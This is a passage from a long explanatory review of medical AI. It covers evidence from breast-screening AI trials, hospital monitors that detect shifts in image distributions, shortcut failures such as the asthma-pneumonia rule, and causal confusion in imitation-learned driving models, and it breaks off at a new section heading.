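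Experiments give more cause for concern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category, but only 46% when it suggested the wrong one. Both studies included far more software errors than a radiologist would see at work.

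Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. After seeing the software's output, the radiologists changed 168 readings from suspicious to normal and only 6 the other way. This moved them closer to the software's own sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 96%. PRAIM's safety net may carry less of this risk because, unlike the normal tag, it appears only after the radiologist has decided and can only prompt the radiologist to add suspicion.

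Radiologists can also be too quick to reject the software. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced one of the two original readers with software, using past scans of 45,602 women from two London centres. Pairs of readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration. The software or the remaining reader had flagged 32% of the cancers that later surfaced between screenings, but just 9% were still flagged after arbitration. Arbitration still benefited healthy women by raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%.

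The readers overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer. Experts had recorded the tumour's location for 84 of them. In 24 of these cases, the software had marked the tumour and nothing else. In 36, it had recalled the woman without correctly marking her cancer. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because software that flags many healthy women will also flag a few whose cancer is somewhere else in the breast. A radiologist who examines the marked spot, finds nothing and rejects the recall is acting sensibly, even though the recall was correct.

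Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations from the software could help readers accept more of its correct recalls. Sánchez is less hopeful, because a persuasive explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer.

### The randomised trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided PRAIM's selection problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. The trial used a different program, Transpara, which scores scans from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

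The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as fewer missed cancers, but the difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, and the result narrowly met that standard.

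The result for sensitivity was stronger, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

A Spanish trial went further and counted low-risk scans as normal without anyone reading them. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compares this strategy with ordinary double reading in the same 31,301 women. Radiologists doing the double reading read every scan, so they had a chance to find cancers in the scans that the software had set aside.

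| Study | Who reads a low-risk scan | Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | Change in reading work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) | Not directly measured |
| MASAI | One radiologist | 6.4 and 5.0 | −44% |
| Spanish trial | Nobody | 7.3 and 6.3 | −64% |

The Spanish strategy found more cancers but increased recalls by 14.8%, which failed the trial's test for that outcome. Eisemann and colleagues had estimated that leaving PRAIM's tagged scans unread would reduce recalls by 15%. Results from one programme may not apply to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, combines MASAI with two other prospective studies but advises against using the pooled figure, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

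### Whether good outcomes can replace known reasons

London's argument that reliability can be enough failed for the COVID-19 detectors but is much stronger here. The researchers tested these systems on ordinary screening populations, and in MASAI they also counted interval cancers, which both the software and the radiologists had missed. These cancers surface even if nobody suspected them at screening, so counting them can reveal the confident errors that a threshold lets through. A shortcut that harmed many women would probably have raised the number of interval cancers.

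A shortcut that harmed only a small group could have escaped notice. MASAI had 175 interval cancers in all, so a subgroup with 5% of them would have had about nine. Even a doubled rate in that subgroup would have been hard to detect.

Still, the evidence seems good enough to justify using MASAI's arrangement in a programme like Sweden's without knowing which features the software uses. Requiring that knowledge would have meant giving up higher sensitivity at the same specificity. But the evidence applies to the arrangement as a whole, including the software version, the scanners, the radiologists and the rule for sharing out the work. Someone who knew which features the software used could judge which changes were likely to matter, but without that knowledge, any substantial change is a reason to test again.

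Software can also change faster than evidence about outcomes arrives. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM's 20 months, but counting interval cancers takes two years. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of the software used in MASAI, 1.7, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. This is an improvement, but it also means the same cut-off sends different scans to a second radiologist.

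A new scanner could shift the scores without any change to the software. If scores rose, radiologists would have more scans to read and more warnings to consider, which would take time. If the scores of cancers fell, more cancers would get normal tags and fewer would set off the safety net, so both protections would weaken together and only the radiologists would remain to catch them. Under MASAI's rule, many of these cancers would have one reader instead of two, and under the Spanish rule they would have none. On Leibig and colleagues' figures, one radiologist finds about 87% of the cancers that two would find, and a reassuring score might lower that further.

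The studies are only partly reassuring about differences between scanners. Decision referral performed well on equipment from three manufacturers, but this doesn't show how it would perform on a machine unlike any in the training data. In the London study, the share of cancers found on Siemens images was 5.7 percentage points lower in the arm with AI than among the human readers, though with only 35 cancers this could be chance. A fault of this kind could also affect many places at once, since 40% of Germany's screening centres use the software, according to Vara's *PRAIM*, a company statement.

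A centre could detect a general shift in the scores by monitoring the share of scans tagged normal, which Vara set at about 60%. But if scores fell only for scans with cancer, that share would hardly change, because only about 6 in 1,000 scans have cancer.

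## Hospital monitors that watch for changes in the images

Tracking the share of mammograms that the software tags as normal is a simple form of shift detection. It requires no diagnoses, so a hospital can start on the first day. More complex detectors compare the images themselves. The studies in this section tested such detectors and related safeguards on models with no documented shortcut. They are therefore good evidence about whether a monitor can detect a change in the images, but only indirect evidence about whether it would detect a shortcut failing.

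### How a shift detector works

A shift detector compares a batch of recent scans with a reference set, which is a collection of scans like those on which the developer validated the model. It usually works as follows:

1. Reduce each image to a short list of numbers, called features. These can be the diagnostic model's own outputs or come from a separate network.
2. Measure how far the batch's features are from those of the reference set.
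3. Estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance this large, for example by shuffling the images between the two groups many times and measuring the distance after each shuffle.
4. Raise an alarm if chance would do so less often than a chosen limit, usually 5%.

One common distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses the average similarity between pairs of images:

distance = similarity within the batch + similarity within the reference set − 2 × similarity between the two

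If the groups are alike, the result is close to zero. Another approach is to train a network to distinguish recent images from reference images. If it succeeds on images it has not seen, the groups must differ.

Checking a whole batch of images can reveal changes that no single image would. If a clinic that used to treat adults of all ages now treats mostly people over 80, each X-ray still looks like one from the reference set, so a detector that flags unusual individual images would miss the change.

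Larger batches reveal smaller changes but take longer to collect. A hospital that takes 100 scans a day fills a batch of 500 in five days, while a clinic that takes ten a day needs 50 days. With the 5% limit, about one test in twenty raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. That is two or three false alarms a year with weekly tests and about 18 with daily ones. A stricter limit reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more small changes unless the batches are larger.

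*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. A well-designed chart keeps false alarms below a set rate and detects real changes with as little delay as possible. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tests such charts on simulated streams of 100 images a day for 60 days. The charts detected a switch from adults' chest X-rays to children's, and a switch from the NIH collection to PadChest, a Spanish collection. Most changes in a working hospital would be subtler than these.

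The model has already processed the scans that trigger an alarm, so the hospital may need to recheck them as well as decide who reads the next ones. A delay of several days may be acceptable where radiologists also read every scan, but a monitor on a vehicle must act within seconds.

### Detecting changes in retinal images

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared three detectors of changes in the images, using 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The model detected 66% of the cases that were serious enough to refer to a specialist, but this rate ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. A clinic that mainly serves one group could therefore get much worse results than the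 validation study suggested.

The researchers simulated such changes by filling the recent batch with a single kind of image or patient. The best detector was a network trained to tell recent images from reference images. The table shows how often it raised an alarm after training on 1,000 images from each group.

| Recent batch contains only | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
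| Patients with other eye diseases | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Women | 4% | 8% | 4% |

With too few training images, the detector flagged all-female batches no more often than its false-alarm rate of about 5%. It needed 30,000 training images to detect 79% of these batches. Collecting the training images also adds to the delay, since half of them have to come from the clinic after the change. The detector easily caught images too poor to interpret, using 100 training images and a batch of 50.

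How easily the detector detected a change had little to do with how much harm the change might do. The grading model found 66% of referable cases in both women and men, so missing the change to an all-female clinic would probably not have mattered. The change to patients with other eye diseases was the easiest of the three to detect, but the model found 82% of referable cases in that group, compared with 58% in other patients, with slightly more false positives.

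Another detector compared only the grading model's outputs. It needed no training on recent images and worked well when the change involved patients with other eye diseases, presumably because those diseases affect the grades. It did not detect a switch to Latin American patients only, who already made up about two-thirds of the reference data. The best detector, with 2,000 training images, detected this switch almost every time.

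### Chest X-rays during the first COVID-19 wave

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real change, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their model checked each X-ray for 14 findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. The researchers repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, leaving a 30-day gap between the two periods. When the pandemic left too few patients to supply 500 images, they extended the period.

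When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the images changed because cloudy patches in both lungs became common and people with other illnesses stayed away from the hospital. Radiologists could easily see both changes. The detector, which combined features from the images with the model's outputs, flagged the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's AUC, averaged over the findings, hardly moved, so someone tracking accuracy alone would have missed the change.

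Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the data have changed. Their result also suggests that a change in the data is not a reliable sign of lower accuracy. But the steady AUC does not show that the model was safe for the new patients. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, and the "true" answers came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have affected those reports too. An average over 14 findings can also hide a fall in one of them. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more but were noisy.

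The researchers also tested smaller, artificial changes with 4,000 images in each group. Replacing 5% of the batch with images of patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. This difference worried the researchers because a hospital could be slower to notice changes affecting some patients than others. The monitor detected an increase in male patients when 40% of a 4,000-image batch was replaced, but with 500 images it missed even the largest increase tested. A big radiology provider can take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

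### An alarm does not establish harm

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, directly tested the difference between change and harm. A neural network turns an image into internal features, then into a diagnosis. Shifting the features in some directions has no effect on the output of the network's last layer. The researchers shifted the features of two chest X-ray models in those directions, and every output stayed the same to within a tiny rounding error. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. The feature monitor correctly detected a change, but that change could not have affected any diagnosis.

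They then altered the images in 30 ways, including changes to brightness, blur and rotation. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. To see which signals could predict harm, the researchers used some kinds of alteration to estimate the harm from others. The average shift in the model's predicted probabilities best predicted the Brier score, which measures the error in those probabilities. But it predicted the loss of AUC less accurately than assuming the average loss did, and a feature-based signal predicted that loss best.

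The two models had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the researchers' minimum of 0.75. Two better models gave the same result in the test where the diagnosis could not change. A hospital should therefore investigate a feature alarm, but not switch off a useful model on that evidence alone.

### Identifying what kind of shift has occurred

The right response to an alarm depends on what has changed. If pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on the X-rays, the hospital can adjust the model's probabilities for the higher rate. If a new scanner has changed the images, the same adjustment could make the probabilities worse. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a method to distinguish a change in how common the disease is (prevalence shift) from a change in the images or patients (covariate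 shift):

1. Test both the model's outputs and features from a separate network for a difference between the recent batch and the reference set.
2. If either test raises an alarm, use the model's outputs to estimate how common the disease is in the batch.
3. Draw a new sample from the labelled reference set in which the disease is equally common.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, attribute the shift to prevalence alone.
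5. If it remains, a covariate shift is present. Compare the outputs as well. If they differed before the adjustment but match after it, prevalence has also changed.

The researchers tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images, drawing 200 random batches for each simulated change. With 500 images, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts on average. When the share of women and the prevalence changed together, it was correct about 75% of the time. In a longer 2024 version of the study by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, it identified 85% of mixed shifts with 1,000 images.

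Using both outputs and features was important. With 1,000 chest X-rays, the best detector using features alone caught every tested change of scanner or sex but only 65% of the prevalence shifts, while the combined detector caught nearly all of them. In the longer version of the paper, detectors using outputs alone caught under 5% of changes in the share of women. With 250 mammography examinations, they caught 25% of scanner changes, compared with at least 80% for most feature-based detectors. This matters for breast screening because the share of scans tagged normal is based on outputs, so a hospital that monitors only that share could miss a scanner change.

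The method can't distinguish a covariate shift caused by new patients from one caused by a new scanner, so someone still has to investigate. Records of patients' ages and the scanners in use would help, but only if the hospital has recorded what changed.

### When a breast-screening centre changes its scanner

A new scanner can shift a model's scores even when the model still ranks patients well. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a breast cancer model's threshold using mammograms from one manufacturer's scanner, then tested the model on three others. The AUC remained good, but the scores shifted, so the same threshold gave a different balance between missed cancers and false alarms. On one scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.295, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

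The researchers corrected the scores without using any diagnoses. Suppose a score of 0.60 is higher than 95% of the scores from the new scanner. The method replaces it with the score that is higher than 95% of those in the reference set, perhaps 0.40. The correction raised the figure for the worst scanner from 0.295 to 0.651. For the other two, the figure hardly changed, but the correction largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. Mammograms from about 250 women on the new scanner were enough for good results.

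They also simulated a software update that made the images sharper, which suddenly upset the balance. Scanner manufacturers decide when to issue such updates and may not warn the AI developer. The simulated centre screened 250 women a week and based each week's correction on the previous two weeks, so the correction for the first week after the update was still based only on images from before it. The balance then recovered quickly.

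The correction assumes that cancer is about as common among the new patients as in the reference set, and that the model still ranks patients equally well. If cancer became more common, scores would correctly rise, but the method would lower them again and the model would miss cancers. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) presents the same alignment technique as a way to detect changes in prevalence. A centre therefore can't tell from the score distribution alone whether to correct the scores. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that a person can check.

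When a hospital plans to change scanners, it has time to test the software more directly. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology tools* recommends processing some tissue slides on both the old and new systems and comparing the software's results. This is harder with X-rays because a second image exposes the patient to more radiation.

### A shortcut can fail while the images look the same

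The most worrying change for a model with a known shortcut is a fall in the agreement rate, q. The cue and the disease can both remain as common as before while the link between them breaks. Take an invented batch of 1,000 scans, of which 200 show disease and 200 carry a marker:

| | At first | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease and marker | 180 | 40 |
| Disease, no marker | 20 | 160 |
| Marker, no disease | 20 | 160 |
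| Neither | 780 | 640 |
| All scans with disease | 200 | 200 |
| All scans with marker | 200 | 200 |
| Agreement rate | 96% | 68% |

In the first batch, 90% of the patients with the disease have the marker. In the second, 20% of patients have it whether or not they have the disease, so the marker no longer helps identify who is ill. A model that relied only on the marker would flag 200 patients in each batch, but it would find 180 of the 200 sick patients in the first and only 40 in the second. A monitor that counted markers or tracked the model's outputs would detect no change.

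A monitor that also picks up the core feature has a better chance of detecting the change. Suppose the disease always causes a visible opacity in the lung. The number of scans with either the marker or the opacity, but not both, would rise from 40 to 320. A detector that compares combinations of features, as the maximum mean discrepancy can, should detect this easily. One that tests each feature separately would miss it, because the marker and the opacity each still appear in 20% of scans. If the model itself used both signs, it would probably give many more middling scores, and even an output monitor might raise an alarm.

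If the signs in the lung are too faint for the detector's features to capture, the detector cannot distinguish the two batches. Changing the threshold or batch size cannot help, and the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses. The identification method of Roschewitz and colleagues would not identify the problem either. It would report no shift or, if its features captured the opacity, a covariate shift, which could equally mean a new scanner.

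The exact balance in this example is artificial, but something similar could happen to a collapsed-lung detector if doctors began leaving more small collapses to heal without a drain while surgeons fitted more drains after chest operations. Usually the number of drains would change too, which might trigger an alarm, but the hospital would still need diagnoses to learn that the shortcut had become less reliable.

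### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled cases. Each one replaces the missing diagnoses with an assumption:

| Method | How it estimates accuracy | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | Averages the model's confidence in its answers | The model is still well calibrated |
| Confidence threshold | Finds the threshold that a share of reference cases equal to the model's accuracy exceeds, then measures the share of new cases above it | The link between confidence and errors is unchanged |
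| Disagreement | Counts how often separately trained models give different answers | The models rarely make the same errors |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to labelled reference cases that resemble the new ones | Similar images still have the same chance of disease |
| Distance between datasets | Learns from altered datasets how accuracy falls as the images change | The new change resembles the practice ones |
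| Error prediction | Trains a second model to predict which answers are wrong | The signs of an error are unchanged |

These assumptions may be reasonable when a scanner produces slightly blurrier images and the model becomes less confident as a result. They are much less reasonable when a shortcut fails. In the invented example, a well-calibrated model that used only the marker would be 90% confident of disease in the 200 marked scans and 97.5% confident of health in the other 800. Its average confidence would be

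0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.96

The estimate of 96% matches the model's true accuracy in the first batch. In the second batch, the markers are equally common, so the estimate is still 96%, but the true accuracy is 68%. Another model that had learned the same shortcut would agree with this one on every scan. Reweighting would help only if the comparison of images took account of the lung.

Badea and colleagues warn more generally that these estimates fail when a shift changes the signal or the errors but not both. Their own error predictions accounted for only 6% to 8% of the variation in error between images, though they caution that this result doesn't count against better versions of the method.

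### A monitor for a known shortcut

A hospital that knows about a shortcut can measure q directly by checking some diagnoses. It needs to record whether each scan has the cue, take random samples of scans with and without it, and obtain a reliable diagnosis for each sampled patient. Then

q = (share with cue × disease rate among them) + (share without cue × healthy rate among them)

In the invented example, this falls from 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.96 to 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.68. A small sample would reveal a change this large. The number of scans showing disease would fall from about 18 to about 4 among 20 marked scans, and rise from about 1 to 10 among 50 unmarked scans.

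The hospital can also decide in advance what value of q is too low. In the invented example used earlier, the model that relied on a shortcut was more accurate than the shortcut-free model only when q was above about 0.79. At a q of 0.68, it would be 85.8% accurate, compared with 90% for the shortcut-free model. If errors in the small group are especially harmful, the alarm threshold should be set well above 0.79.

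For a rare disease, q can be high even if the cue identifies none of the sick patients, as in the COVID-19 example. The hospital should therefore also track the disease rate and the model's error rates separately among patients with and without the cue.

An audit's accuracy also depends on which patients it includes and how they are labeled. If doctors confirm only the cases that the model flags, the audit will miss the sick patients the model classifies as healthy. Kore and colleagues point out that an audit can also become outdated. If it keeps sampling 90 men and 10 women after women become the majority of patients, its average will no longer represent the hospital's patients. For a collapsed-lung detector, whoever checks the X-ray may also see the drain and infer the diagnosis from it, so independent evidence such as a CT scan would be better.

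Such an audit is practical for a common disease and a cue that staff already record. It is much harder in breast screening, where a random audit of 1,000 women would contain only about six cancers, too few to reveal anything but a drastic failure. The audit also can't protect against a shortcut that nobody has found, so a hospital would still want a general shift detector. None of the monitoring studies described here tested such an audit.

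### What regulators require

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021. As Koch and colleagues explain, it requires manufacturers to monitor a device's performance and safety throughout its life, and to tell the authorities when they take corrective action. Koch and colleagues propose a shift detector as part of this monitoring, though the regulation doesn't prescribe one, with each alarm leading to an investigation of the cause and the likely harm. The manufacturer would need continuing access to the hospital's images, which raises questions of data protection.

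The EU's AI Act adds a duty to monitor high-risk AI after sale, but in 2026 lawmakers postponed its start. The rules for standalone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and the remaining high-risk deadline is August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, where the original act placed medical devices. The 2026 changes also aim to remove double regulation, according to *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026), so the act may add less to the existing device rules than its first version did.

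The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the model, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan is optional, but it could suit a correction that alters a device's scores after sale, like the one for mammography scanners.

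In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including how to detect drift. The request imposed no duties. Manufacturers must already report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* notes that the database has no way to record a change in the patients or their data, because such a change is not an "adverse event". So one hospital could discover that a shortcut had stopped working, and others using the same model might not hear of it until a patient was harmed.

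## Pneumonia triage and learned driving, where use of the model breaks the correlation

A hospital's shift detector checks for changes that come from outside the model, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients. But using a model can also change the link between a cue and an outcome. Doctors may treat patients differently after seeing a prediction, and the situations a self-driving car encounters depend on how it has driven so far.

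### The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, involving several institutions, that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for low-risk patients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a fixed weight. Another method produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

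Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but the asthmatic patients in the data did die less often than pneumonia patients in general. The doctors' interpretation was that asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to produce this lower death rate. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract, reports this interpretation with a "probably". Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

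The prediction was accurate as long as asthmatic patients kept getting this care, but the project's purpose was to use the prediction to decide who got it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and a hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. The model correctly predicts 6% for the asthmatic patients, the hospital sends them home, and 20% of them die.

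A shift detector would not prevent this, because the patients arriving at the hospital would look just like those in the training data. Abstention would not help either if the model was confident. Comparing the predictions with actual deaths would reveal the error, but only after patients had died.

The readable rules and the logistic regression model both show the shortcut, and the project's members assumed the neural networks had learned it too. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they chose not to use the networks on patients because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, which could lead a network to recommend sending them home. The project instead used logistic regression, where the members could correct the asthma error by changing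 a single weight. Nobody measured the harm the networks would have done.

Their caution seems justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

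An expert can delete or redraw a suspicious curve, but can't learn the right curve from the data. Learning it would require records of asthmatic patients who went without the extra care, and Caruana notes that collecting them would be unethical. Deleting the curve may also leave some of the effect in place, because the model includes wheezing, which is common in asthma and could carry part of the same pattern.

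Even the uncorrected model could be useful where its predictions don't affect anyone's care, such as for estimating how many deaths a hospital should expect. A hospital could also use it only to add care, by admitting patients whom doctors would have sent home. Asthmatic patients would then still go to intensive care, and the link would hold. But this would not reduce admissions, which was the project's aim.

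### Accurate predictions that harm patients

In the asthma example, the deaths would worsen the model's measured performance. But a model can also harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows.

Their main example is hypothetical. A medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours do tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. Invented figures for 100 patients of each kind show the effect on the AUC:

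| | Slow-growing tumour, alive after six months | Fast-growing tumour, alive after six months | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the model, everyone treated | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| With the model, only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients have died, and the model looks better because the two groups now differ more.

Tumour growth is a genuine sign of how long a patient will live, and a doctor might well use it, so it is not a shortcut here. The mistake is to treat a prediction of survival under the old treatment policy as if it showed who needs treatment. Removing shortcuts from a model would therefore not prevent this kind of harm.

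Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC implies in a simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no feature, and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one.

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
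| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

A hospital that withdrew a model whenever its AUC fell would sometimes withdraw one that was saving lives. For example, if doctors give an effective treatment to the patients the model rates at highest risk, fewer of those patients die, and the model becomes less accurate at predicting who will die.

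Calibration is more informative but still doesn't show whether a model helps or harms patients. In the radiotherapy example, a calibrated model would have predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived. This gap shows that something changed, but a model that helps patients also produces a gap, because more of them survive than it predicted. The researchers prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes had no effect on the outcome, so the model has not improved any treatment decision.

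The hospital therefore has to measure what happens to patients. It could compare survival in each group before and after it introduces the model, but other changes in care during the same period could also affect survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares outcomes for all their patients with outcomes for the other caregivers' patients. The Swedish breast-screening trial provided similar evidence.

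Withholding a treatment can also stop doctors from learning that it has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse. ECMO might later improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital would have no recent cases to show it.

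These arguments rest on theory, simulations and hypothetical cases, so they show how such harm could arise but not how often it does.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Many driving models learn by imitation. They receive recordings of what an expert driver saw and did, and learn to predict the driver's next action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates a problem with this method with the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

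Braking usually lasts a few seconds, so the dashboard's brake light is on in almost every image in which the driver is braking. A model that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. But when the model is driving, the light stays off until the model brakes, and the model doesn't brake until the light comes on. Covering the dashboard in the training images would make the model drive better, even though it would have less information. De Haan and colleagues call it causal confusion when a model treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause.

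They tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Some models also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. All the models predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When the models acted on their own, those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never caught up. In Pong, the model that received the previous action was better at predicting the expert's moves but worse at playing.

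The researchers had added this cue on purpose, but a test by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V suggests that the problem also arises when no cue is added. A model that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving held back from training better than a model that did not. When driving in the game, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions as the other model.

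De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy that finds the right features by trying them out:

1. Separate the input into distinct features. For the games, another network compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Train one network to imitate the expert while randomly switching features off, so that it learns to act on any subset of them.
3. Let the network act using different subsets, and record its score each time.
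4. Estimate from the scores which features help and which do harm.
5. Keep the subset that seems best.

On the two control tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong and one other game, the model did as well as one that had never seen the previous action. In another version of the method, an expert says what to do in situations where the subsets disagree most. This version needed few questions to the expert on the control tasks but did not work on the games.

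The remedy depends on separating the features cleanly, and the researchers tested it only on fairly simple tasks. Testing subsets of features on a real road would mean putting models that drive badly in control of a car, so a developer would need a realistic simulator. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a method that learns from recordings alone, but it works only on the narrower problem of models that copy the previous action.

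### Why a car may stay stopped

The car's own speed can mislead a driving model in the same way as the brake light. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording has ten images a second. The rule "if the car is stopped, stay stopped" is right for all but the last of the 300 images, when the driver moves off. A model that followed this rule would match the recording almost perfectly, but it would never leave the light if it were driving the car.

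Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call this the inertia problem. They trained models on up to 100 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator and then let them drive. Some trips failed because the car stood still until time ran out, and the share of such failures rose with more training data. In most conditions, models trained on only 10 hours of data did best. More hours of ordinary driving mostly add examples of stopped cars staying stopped, which strengthens the shortcut.

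The network needs the speed input, because a driver has to know the car's speed to decide when to brake. Codevilla and colleagues kept that input and also trained the network to estimate the speed from the camera image, which made it more likely to detect things that affect speed, such as traffic lights and free space. In a new town with new weather, this raised the share of successful trips from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic it rose only from 54% to 56%, and some cars still failed to move off.

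### Good scores without looking at the road

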